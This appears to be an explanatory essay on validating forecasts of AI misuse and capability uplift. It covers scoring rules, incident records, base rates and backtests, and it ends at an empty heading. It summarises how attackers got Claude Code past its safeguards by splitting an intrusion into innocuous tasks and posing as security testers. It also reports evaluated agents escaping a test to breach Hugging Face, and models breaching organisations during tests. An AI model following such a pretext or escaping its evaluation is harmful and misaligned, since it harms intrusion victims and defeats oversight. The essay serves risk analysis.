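# Checking Forecasts of AI Misuse and Capability Uplift Against Past Cases and Controlled Trials

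## What the forecasts claim and what it means to check them

A misuse forecast estimates the probability of an attack carried out with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), the number of such attacks in a year, or the resulting deaths or financial losses. An uplift forecast is narrower. It estimates uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than a similar person does with other tools, such as the internet. AI developers use both kinds of forecast to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Most of the debate so far has been about biological weapons and cyber attacks.

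Many of these estimates are still expressed in words rather than numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the risk-management group SaferAI, that a word like "significantly" is much harder to falsify than a number. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals do not change, someone has to re-examine its assumptions. But this check works only if everyone agrees on what the number measures.

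### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is about what a model can do, for example, that AI will first match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments after 2030. An uplift claim is about how much a model helps people, for example, that novices with a chatbot will finish a set of laboratory tasks more often than novices with only the internet. A harm claim is about what will happen in the world, for example, that there is a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths.

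All of these are real forecasts. The capability and harm claims come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert raised the harm estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched the virologists. A wet-lab trial tested the uplift claim in 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the trial's result that were collected beforehand.

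The claims differ most in what it takes to settle them. Anyone with access to the model and the test questions can settle the capability claim quickly. Settling the uplift claim took 153 participants and eight weeks in a laboratory. The harm claim can't be settled until the end of 2028. The claims that are harder to settle are more useful to policymakers, since a test score matters to them only for what might follow from it. It is always tempting to check an easier claim and report the result as evidence for a harder one. Murray and colleagues find the same problem in developers' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for capabilities, the source of the risk, but don't measure the risk itself.

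Parry and colleagues asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, which they defined to include accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases. Quoting the answer as the risk of bioterrorism therefore overstates that risk.

### From capability to damage

Five steps connect the three claims: a model has a capability, the capability gives somebody uplift, somebody decides to attack, the attack succeeds, and it does damage.

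Murray and colleagues turn the chain into arithmetic. In their risk models, the expected damage in a year is a product of four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Even a perfect measurement of how much an AI model raises criminals' success rate would not be enough to predict the harm, which also depends on how many attacks they attempt and how much each success costs the victim. Suppose, hypothetically, that fifty criminal groups each make four attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The annual damage is $20 million. If a new AI model doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the damage doubles to $40 million. But if the groups also switch from a few large firms to many small ones, each making twelve attempts a year at $500,000 per success, the damage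 is $30 million.

An attack has several steps that all have to work, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step. If four steps succeed with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80% and 10%, the whole attack succeeds 6.5% of the time. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises this to 7.2%, while one that raises the last step from 10% to 30% triples it. Even a dramatic demonstration of AI skill at an easy step is therefore weak evidence of danger. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift in their cyber work for any step that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time.

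Each link can fail independently. A model's capability gives a person uplift only if that person asks the right question, recognises a good answer and carries it out. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, typically stops once the harmful output appears. It therefore doesn't show whether anybody could have used the output, or whether a search engine would have served as well.

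AI capability can advance faster than forecasters expect while the uplift measured in a trial falls short of their predictions, as happened in 2025. In April, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, years before most of the surveyed forecasters expected it. In that summer's wet-lab trial, 5.2% of novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively. The forecasts for the test and the trial came from different surveys of different people, and one trial with so few successes cannot establish that there was no uplift. Still, anyone who raised their uplift forecast for that trial because of o3's result would have made it less accurate.

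The decision to attack is even harder to measure in a laboratory. People who enrol in a trial have agreed to do some tasks, so their results don't show how many people elsewhere want to cause an epidemic. The links also affect each other. If attacks become easier, more people may try them, and simply multiplying separately estimated factors misses this effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model it, and that their method probably understates total damage where damage is fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total.

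The same caution applies in reverse. A year without an attack does not refute an uplift claim, because perhaps nobody tried.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that ransomware attacks, as counted by a named security firm, will rise next year. If the count falls, her forecast could still have been right, because it left a 30% chance that attacks would not rise. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Small probabilities are even harder to check this way. A forecaster who puts the chance of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and one who puts it at 1.5% would both expect a year without one.

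Meteorologists had argued over how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now bears his name. For a yes-or-no question, the usual form of the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast of 70% scores

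- (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if attacks rise;
- (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not.

Lower is better, and the score for a set of questions is the average. Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula gives twice these values, so it is worth checking which version an author has used.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster announces *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she does best by announcing the probability she believes. If she correctly believes 70% but announces 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

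On a single question, luck affects a forecaster's result much more than skill does. Over many questions luck averages out, so we can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. If a hundred unrelated events are each correctly given a 70% chance, between 61 and 79 of them will happen about 95% of the time. If only 45 happen, bad luck is not a reasonable explanation, even though no single outcome contradicts its forecast. Ten questions are far less informative, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or fewer of ten such events happen about one time in twenty.

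It matters that the questions are unrelated, because questions about AI tend to share a cause, the general pace of progress. A forecaster who misjudges that pace can miss in the same direction on twenty benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI models), and those misses are closer to one mistake than to twenty. The questions should also be of the same kind. A good record on capability questions is a poor guide to accuracy on harm, for the reasons shown in the chain.

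Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30 of 100 forecast events happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who answers 60% on 40 questions, of which 24 come true, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 come true. The second forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.21 (lower is better), because they could tell the likelier events from the others.

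The forecaster who answered 30% throughout was giving the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is a natural benchmark because a forecasting method that cannot beat it adds nothing, but it depends on which reference class is chosen. For example, the rate of ransomware attacks on all the world's hospitals over ten years will differ from the rate for large hospitals in one country since 2024. The wider class has more cases, but they are less similar to the one being forecast.

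A backtest can check a forecasting method without waiting for future events. Researchers give the method data up to a past date, such as the end of 2022, and compare its output for 2023 and 2024 with what happened. The weakness is leakage, in which knowledge of the outcomes influences the forecast. Someone who remembers 2023 will tend to design a method that gets 2023 right, and a language model trained on text from 2025 may already contain the answers.

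The result of a check has external validity if it also holds for people, models and settings beyond those checked. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, lists weak external validity among the common faults of current AI tests. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that misuse research has a special difficulty because researchers cannot ethically ask participants to build a weapon. Researchers set a harmless stand-in task instead, and success at it does not always predict success at the real task.

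### Validation and expert review

Validation compares a forecast with outcomes, while expert review compares it with other opinions. Authors call a forecast "validated" in either case, so readers have to check which comparison they made.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyber attack. For each, they estimate a baseline risk with little or no use of AI. One expert in the relevant field then "validates the parameter values" and suggests corrections. The baselines reflect real outcomes because they draw on threat data and past cases, and the expert's review adds a second opinion.

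SaferAI also tested the review process. Before sending twelve probabilities to one of the cyber experts, the team falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he was reading with care, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right, because a reviewer who catches numbers that conflict with his beliefs will still tend to accept those that reflect his own errors. The team's work with language models as stand-ins for experts has a similar limit. The models' estimates of uplift from two similar benchmarks came within 3.6 percentage points of each other, which shows consistency, but both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

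Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, most of the experts and generalists in the virology survey agreed that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. Another expert reading the same arguments in 2024 might well have approved them, and the error became clear only from a test result.

Some estimates get only internal review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that an internal committee at OpenAI approved the company's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and that no third party validated them. An outside review would have added useful independence, but it would still have been a review rather than a test against past cases or controlled trials.

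The same is true outside AI. Safety engineers have long distinguished three ways to check a risk analysis: comparing it with operating experience, comparing it with a parallel analysis of the same installation, and peer review. Only the first is validation in the sense used here. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) found that although several industries use such analyses widely, researchers have paid much less attention to whether they are valid.

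A specialist reviewing a forecast can spot a missing step in an attack, a step counted twice or a base rate from the wrong reference class before anyone is hurt. For events that have never happened, review may be one of the few checks available. But to validate a forecast, the forecaster has to name in advance an observation that would count against it. Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before uplift trials report, and they offer one prediction that security firms could check against their own records. One of their models implies a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware attacks (in which the attackers lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them) per criminal group once AI models reach near-perfect scores on BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The rise should be large enough for firms that track such groups to see. If AI models reach those scores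 and attacks per group stay flat, that counts against their model, regardless of who has reviewed it.

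## What records of past misuse can establish

Past misuse can be used to check a forecast only if someone recorded it. There are four kinds of record: a public database that editors compile case by case, an automated monitor that scans the news, the threat reports in which AI developers describe abuse of their own models, and the ordinary statistics on cyber attacks. These records cover different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses as well as actual harm.

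### How a case enters each record

The AI Incident Database collects news articles, court filings and other documents, which its editors call reports. They file all the reports about one event under a single incident number. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so counting reports as cases would have overstated the number of cases about fourfold.

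*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five things editors must establish before they add an incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To decide on the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They judge this from published documents, and they record allegations without ruling on whether those allegations are true.

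Under the guide's rules, editors normally leave out aggregate claims that they can't break down into identifiable events, so a developer's announcement that it has banned several hundred accounts does not add several hundred incidents. They also usually leave out attempts that a built-in safeguard stopped. An attempt counts as a near miss only if something outside the system stopped it, such as a bank employee who intervenes before the victim of a voice-cloning scam transfers the money. Better safeguards would therefore lower the count even if just as many people were trying to misuse AI.

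The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software instead of editors to classify AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly have followed) and unrelated stories. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

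These two methods give very different totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 a month. Even the OECD's methodology page gives two averages, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Both records also cover much more than misuse, including car crashes and discriminatory algorithms, so neither total can be used to check a misuse forecast.

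OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for abuse among their own users and publish reports on it. They can read what the attackers typed, so these reports contain detail that no journalist could get. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind a set of fake personas asked ChatGPT for code to automate their social media logins and for help polishing their work reports. But the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. That total includes only the networks OpenAI acted against, and nobody knows how many it missed.

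Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) welcomes the threat reports from Google and Anthropic because they give a more complete view of misuse.

Conventional cyber datasets record a case when the victim organisation notices a breach and tells a regulator, an insurer, an investigator or the press. These datasets are older and larger, and SaferAI used data of this kind for the baselines in its risk models. But victims seldom know whether the attacker used AI. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that incident reports rarely specify which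 AI models were involved.

The cyber statistics measure damage without showing AI's part in it, and the developers' logs that do show AI's part record little of the damage. To check a forecast of AI-enabled harm, someone would have to match individual accounts to individual breaches. As a step towards this, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, contributed some of Anthropic's findings on banned accounts to the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. But findings about what banned accounts asked for don't identify which breaches those accounts caused.

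### A single case: GTG-1002

The best-known case so far is an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

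The figure that attracted the most attention was Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude also made things up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything.

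Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared these privately. Both comments appear in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Sharing the indicators privately may well have helped defenders, but it doesn't let the public check the account.

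Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture." A developer's stake in its own account is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

The attribution to China is also hard to assess. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, and attackers who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said there was further evidence he could not disclose. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was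 odd for state hackers to choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen. If they did, the case is a poor guide to attackers who want to stay hidden.

Some of the doubts were about capability. In late 2025, independent researchers said that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step attacks without human input. Later evidence has weakened that objection. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and AI agents had broken into real companies during tests with no human attacker.

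Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. That remains unknown. The 80% to 90% figure describes the share of the work done by AI, not how much more the attackers achieved by using it. The closest thing to a measure of uplift is Klein's estimate that the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI, but this comes from an insider and concerns labour saved. Without AI, the group might have hired ten people and attacked the same 30 targets, or it might have attacked only three.

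If Anthropic's account is broadly right, GTG-1002 is strong evidence against any forecast that gave an AI agent almost no chance of doing most of the hands-on work in a real intrusion by the end of 2025. One case is enough to show that something is possible, but it is almost no help in estimating how often it happens or how much damage it does.

A second source can strengthen a case. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel guest networks to deliver malware, and Microsoft had published its own account of the technique in July 2026. Microsoft's account makes it much more likely that the attacks happened as described, but Anthropic's logs remain the only evidence of Claude's contribution to them.

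### From cases to a trend

With a series of cases, a forecaster can ask whether misuse is growing. The difficulty is that a record contains only the cases that somebody detected and reported:

reported cases = true cases × share detected and reported

Suppose there are 200 cases of some kind of misuse in one year and 250 in the next, while investigators get better at finding them.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
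|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| Share detected and reported | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Reported cases | 40 | 100 | × 2.5 |

Reports rise 2.5-fold while misuse rises by a quarter. The bottom row would look the same if detection had stayed at 20% and true cases had risen from 200 to 500, so someone who sees only that row can't tell which happened. If detection had reached 60%, the same 100 reports would mean about 167 cases, and misuse would have fallen. A series of reports shows the trend in misuse only if detection is stable or we know how it changed.

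In an Anthropic study, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They concluded that attackers were doing more dangerous things with AI, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

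That caveat matters more because Anthropic improved its detection of cyber misuse in response to GTG-1002, which it found in September 2025, about where the two halves of the study meet. The 832 accounts were also a subset of those banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify the activity. If investigators examined serious cases more thoroughly in the second half, the share of serious cases would rise even if the attackers had not changed.

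A rising share doesn't even require more serious cases. If there had been 174 accounts at medium risk or above in each half, out of 521 in the first and 311 in the second, the shares would be 33% and 56%. (These counts are hypothetical, but they do add up to 832.)

Guru and colleagues make a better argument from the kind of help attackers asked for. Requests for help developing tools fell by 12%, while requests for help finding user accounts inside a network, which usually means the attacker has already got in, rose by 8.9%. Better detection would not produce this shift if it improved equally for all types of misuse, but it would if it were aimed at the most dangerous users, so the finding is suggestive rather than conclusive.

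One way to estimate the number of missing cases is to compare two records compiled independently. If one has 40 cases, the other has 50 and 10 appear in both, the second contains a quarter of the first record's cases. If it also contains a quarter of all cases, there are about 200 in total. Independence is doubtful here because developers pass leads to each other and the public databases draw on the same news stories. Both practices increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low.

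Even a complete record of attacks that used AI would lack a comparison group, because it would not show which attacks the same people would have made without AI. In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge uplift from an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but its investigators can observe only what happened with AI and have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### What distorts the count

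Undetected cases are the largest gap in these records, and they differ systematically from detected ones. Attackers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no developer can read the logs. When Mai and colleagues tested fourteen models on fraud and cybercrime scenarios, 5.6% of all responses contained ready-to-use material or better, compared with 22.5% of responses from open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. Developers' reports therefore miss private use of some of the models that help criminals most.

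Monitoring can fail on hosted models too. One criminal described in Anthropic's 2026 report spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the activity ran under a legitimate customer's credentials. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may explain this, as Anthropic suggests, but it would also have found none if the misuse had escaped detection.

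Other cases are detected but never published. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a breach, and which cases become public depends on who is looking for them. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Media attention also changes over time. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, they will find more AI scams, and they will also describe more of the scams they would have covered anyway as AI scams.

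Heavy coverage can also turn one case into several. OECD's monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and OECD warns that articles appearing later are likely to be misclassified as separate events. Famous cases are therefore most at risk of being counted twice, including the GTG-1002 campaign, which people argued about for weeks. Developers' reports can duplicate a case when two companies each describe the part of an operation that used their own model and give the attackers different names.

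Press accounts can also get the numbers wrong. CyberScoop's article on GTG-1002 opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had said the group *targeted* roughly 30 and succeeded in a handful of cases. A monitor that relies on news articles will copy mistakes like this. Dates can be wrong too. Guru and colleagues, writing for Anthropic itself, say the company disrupted the campaign in November 2025, but that is when it published its report.

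Sometimes there is no obviously correct way to count incidents. One criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one incident or as about 200. The AI Incident Database allows editors to record both a campaign and an individual event within it, if each is useful on its own. This is sensible for an archive, but anyone who adds up the entries can count the same event twice.

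Missing denominators cause a different sort of mistake. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% if people used AI twice as much in 2025, but risen by about 24% if use grew by a quarter. The count is consistent with either, and Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Likewise, 69% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to develop attack capabilities, but the sample included only accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and could describe in detail, so the figure isn't the share of all cybercriminals who use Claude this way.

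It can also be hard to establish whether an incident involved AI. Victims may be unable to tell that a chatbot wrote a phishing email, which leads to undercounting. A journalist may call a video AI-generated because a detection tool flagged it, but Atherton and McGregor warn that a detector's output alone may not be enough to establish that. Even when AI was certainly used, its importance may be unclear. In October 2025 OpenAI described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. If the same scam would have reached the same victims a week later without AI, an editor who applied the causal test strictly would exclude it, while OpenAI would reasonably include it as misuse of its product.

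MIT's *Incident view* uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk and severity of harm. A count of "malicious" incidents from this source is therefore affected by the model's classification errors as well as the database's gaps.

Finally, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's editors continue to add incidents to earlier years. Anyone scoring a forecast against these counts therefore needs to say which copy of the data they used and when they downloaded it. Counts for recent years will also tend to be too low at first, because some reports arrive late.

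### When a test gets loose

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cyber tasks escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

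The number of AI misuse cases here depends on how misuse is defined and what is counted. If misuse means people using AI to do damage, there were none, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to attack these organisations. If it means unauthorised intrusions carried out by AI, there were four victims. Counting companies' disclosures would give two cases, and counting attackers would give about 700 for Hugging Face alone.

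Existing records would also classify the breakouts differently from one another. The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures confined to testing, but these were not. Its guide distinguishes misuse, where someone intends harm, from failure, where a system does something harmful contrary to its task. The breakouts fit failure better, though not perfectly, since the agents' task was to hack and they went after the wrong targets. The OECD's definition covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so it requires no finding about intent. Conventional cyber data counts break-ins regardless of whether a person or an AI system carried them out.

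These rules test different forecasts, and none of them is wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2025 that criminals would use AI agents in at least three major intrusions the following year. Counting the breakouts towards that total would give her credit for something she didn't predict. It would be just as wrong to leave them out when scoring a forecast of all damage from AI-run cyber attacks. The forecaster has to choose the rule before the year starts, because afterwards everyone will know whose forecast each rule favours.

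One of the seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report is distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's output without permission. This concerns Anthropic, but few people who worry about AI misuse have it in mind, and a total that includes it is not comparable with one that doesn't.

### Backtests where attacks are frequent

Changes in the rate of ordinary cyber attacks are easier to detect because there are so many attacks. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a year in which we expect 400 will have between about 360 and 440 about 95% of the time, so a doubling would clearly not be chance. If we expect only four, chance can easily produce anything from one to eight, so a doubling may not reflect any real change. Yearly comparisons are useless for bioterrorism because whole decades may contain only a few relevant attacks.

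Cyentia, a cyber risk analysis firm, forecasts how likely an organisation is to have an incident in the coming year. *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* tests its model by fitting it to data ending in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, and comparing each forecast with the year that followed. All three outcomes fell within the model's confidence interval. The first forecast was the most accurate. The second predicted an increase but not how steep it would be, and the third caught up with the growth but may have missed some flattening at the end.

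Cyentia deserves credit for this check, which few forecasters publish. All three outcomes fell within the forecast intervals, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wide enough interval contains almost any outcome. Cyentia itself says they were "technically" within the intervals. The company gives no score and no comparison with a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will resemble this one. The forecast was also furthest off when the trend changed, which is when people most want a forecast. A sudden increase in attacks because of AI would be another such change. Thousands of incidents make each year's rate precise, but three years provide only three tests of whether the model can predict a change in trend.

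The AI Incident Database has enough entries for a backtest too. The winning team in an AI forecasting hackathon used it to project that AI incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The team fitted a curve to the yearly totals, giving more weight to recent years and allowing the trend to change in 2021. Simulations around the curve gave a median of 1,902 incidents in 2030, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500.

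The team calculated the 6- to 11-fold rise by dividing the ends of the interval by 215, which it described as the figure for 2025. But its table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median forecast for 2025. Measured from that forecast, the projected rise is about 4- to 8-fold.

The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, each time using only data from earlier years. It compared these forecasts with a naive baseline, which was the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

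| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

On average the model beats the baseline by a wide margin, but its whole advantage comes from 2024. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023. Another year of data could narrow or widen the gap, and three years are too few to tell which kind of year is typical.

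The intervals have even less support. The team adjusted their width until all three test years fell inside, so that result is not independent evidence that the intervals are reliable. Even without the adjustment, three hits would prove little, since intervals that were right only half the time would be right three times in a row one time in eight. The test also used forecasts one year ahead, while the headline projection extends about five years ahead. In addition, the team had constrained the model to avoid forecasting a dip.

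The evidence is weaker still for misuse. The team projected that incidents involving malicious actors would rise from 83 in 2024 to 691 in 2030, but the published comparison with the baseline covers only the total for all incident types. The team acknowledged that the number of reported incidents depends on reporting habits as well as actual events, and expected new European laws to increase reporting. Reported incidents could therefore rise to 1,902 while harm grows much less.

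The 2025 total is the only outcome so far that the team could not have tuned the model to fit. The model forecast 302 incidents, and Stanford HAI's figure is 362. Some of the gap probably comes from the database rather than the forecast, because the two sources also differ on the 2024 total, with 215 in the team's copy and 233 in Stanford's. Scaling the forecast up by the same proportion gives about 327, which is still too low. The model's forecasts have now been too low in all four years with a result, so if it has a consistent bias, it is towards predicting too few database entries.

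## Estimating the rate of attacks that are rare or have never happened

Cyentia could test its forecasts against thousands of incidents, but no terrorist has ever carried out a biological attack that killed 100,000 people, so forecasts of one can't be tested that way. A long period without such an attack does limit how high the risk can plausibly have been, though it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

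### The rule of three

Suppose the chance of such an attack is the same every year, and call it *p*. If one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a long quiet period becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the quiet record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives solves

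(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk after 50 years without an attack is 3/50, or 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has lost none of her first 100 patients can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but she can't claim that the rate is zero.

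An upper bound is not a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a simple estimate when nothing has happened yet, which gives 0.8% after 50 years. Another approach is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of beliefs about the risk before seeing the data, and updates it. The same 50 quiet years can produce any of these figures:

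| Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% |
| 2/(5*n*) | 0.8% |
| Bayesian average, Jeffreys prior (extra weight near 0% and 100%) | 1.0% |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior (all values equally likely) | 1.9% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 6% |

The Jeffreys and uniform priors are hard to call neutral, although statisticians use them to keep their own opinions out of the answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that such priors give quite different answers when there are no events. Both priors also start with a 50% chance that the risk is above one half, which is implausible for epidemics.

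Winkler and colleagues prefer to include what is already known in the estimate. In their example, none of 167 patients has had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. If doctors also know that the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and expect the new one to be similar, the estimated risk falls to about 0.02%. AI-assisted epidemics have no comparable past record, so the prior estimate has to come from someone's judgement. That judgement largely determines the result because there are no events to correct it.

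Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the risk without AI can make the risk that AI adds look too small. Suppose an analyst expects a yearly risk of 7% with AI. If she takes the upper bound of 6% as the risk without AI, then AI seems to add one percentage point, but with a lower estimate of 0.8%, it seems to add more than six. Winkler and colleagues met the same problem when a screening programme gave Smith's newborn daughter its first positive result, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the "conservative" upper bound for false positives, and 5.3% using their best estimate. Quigley and colleagues also warn that multiplying the upper bounds for every step of an attack gives a result far more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires.

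### Telling 0.3% from 1.5%

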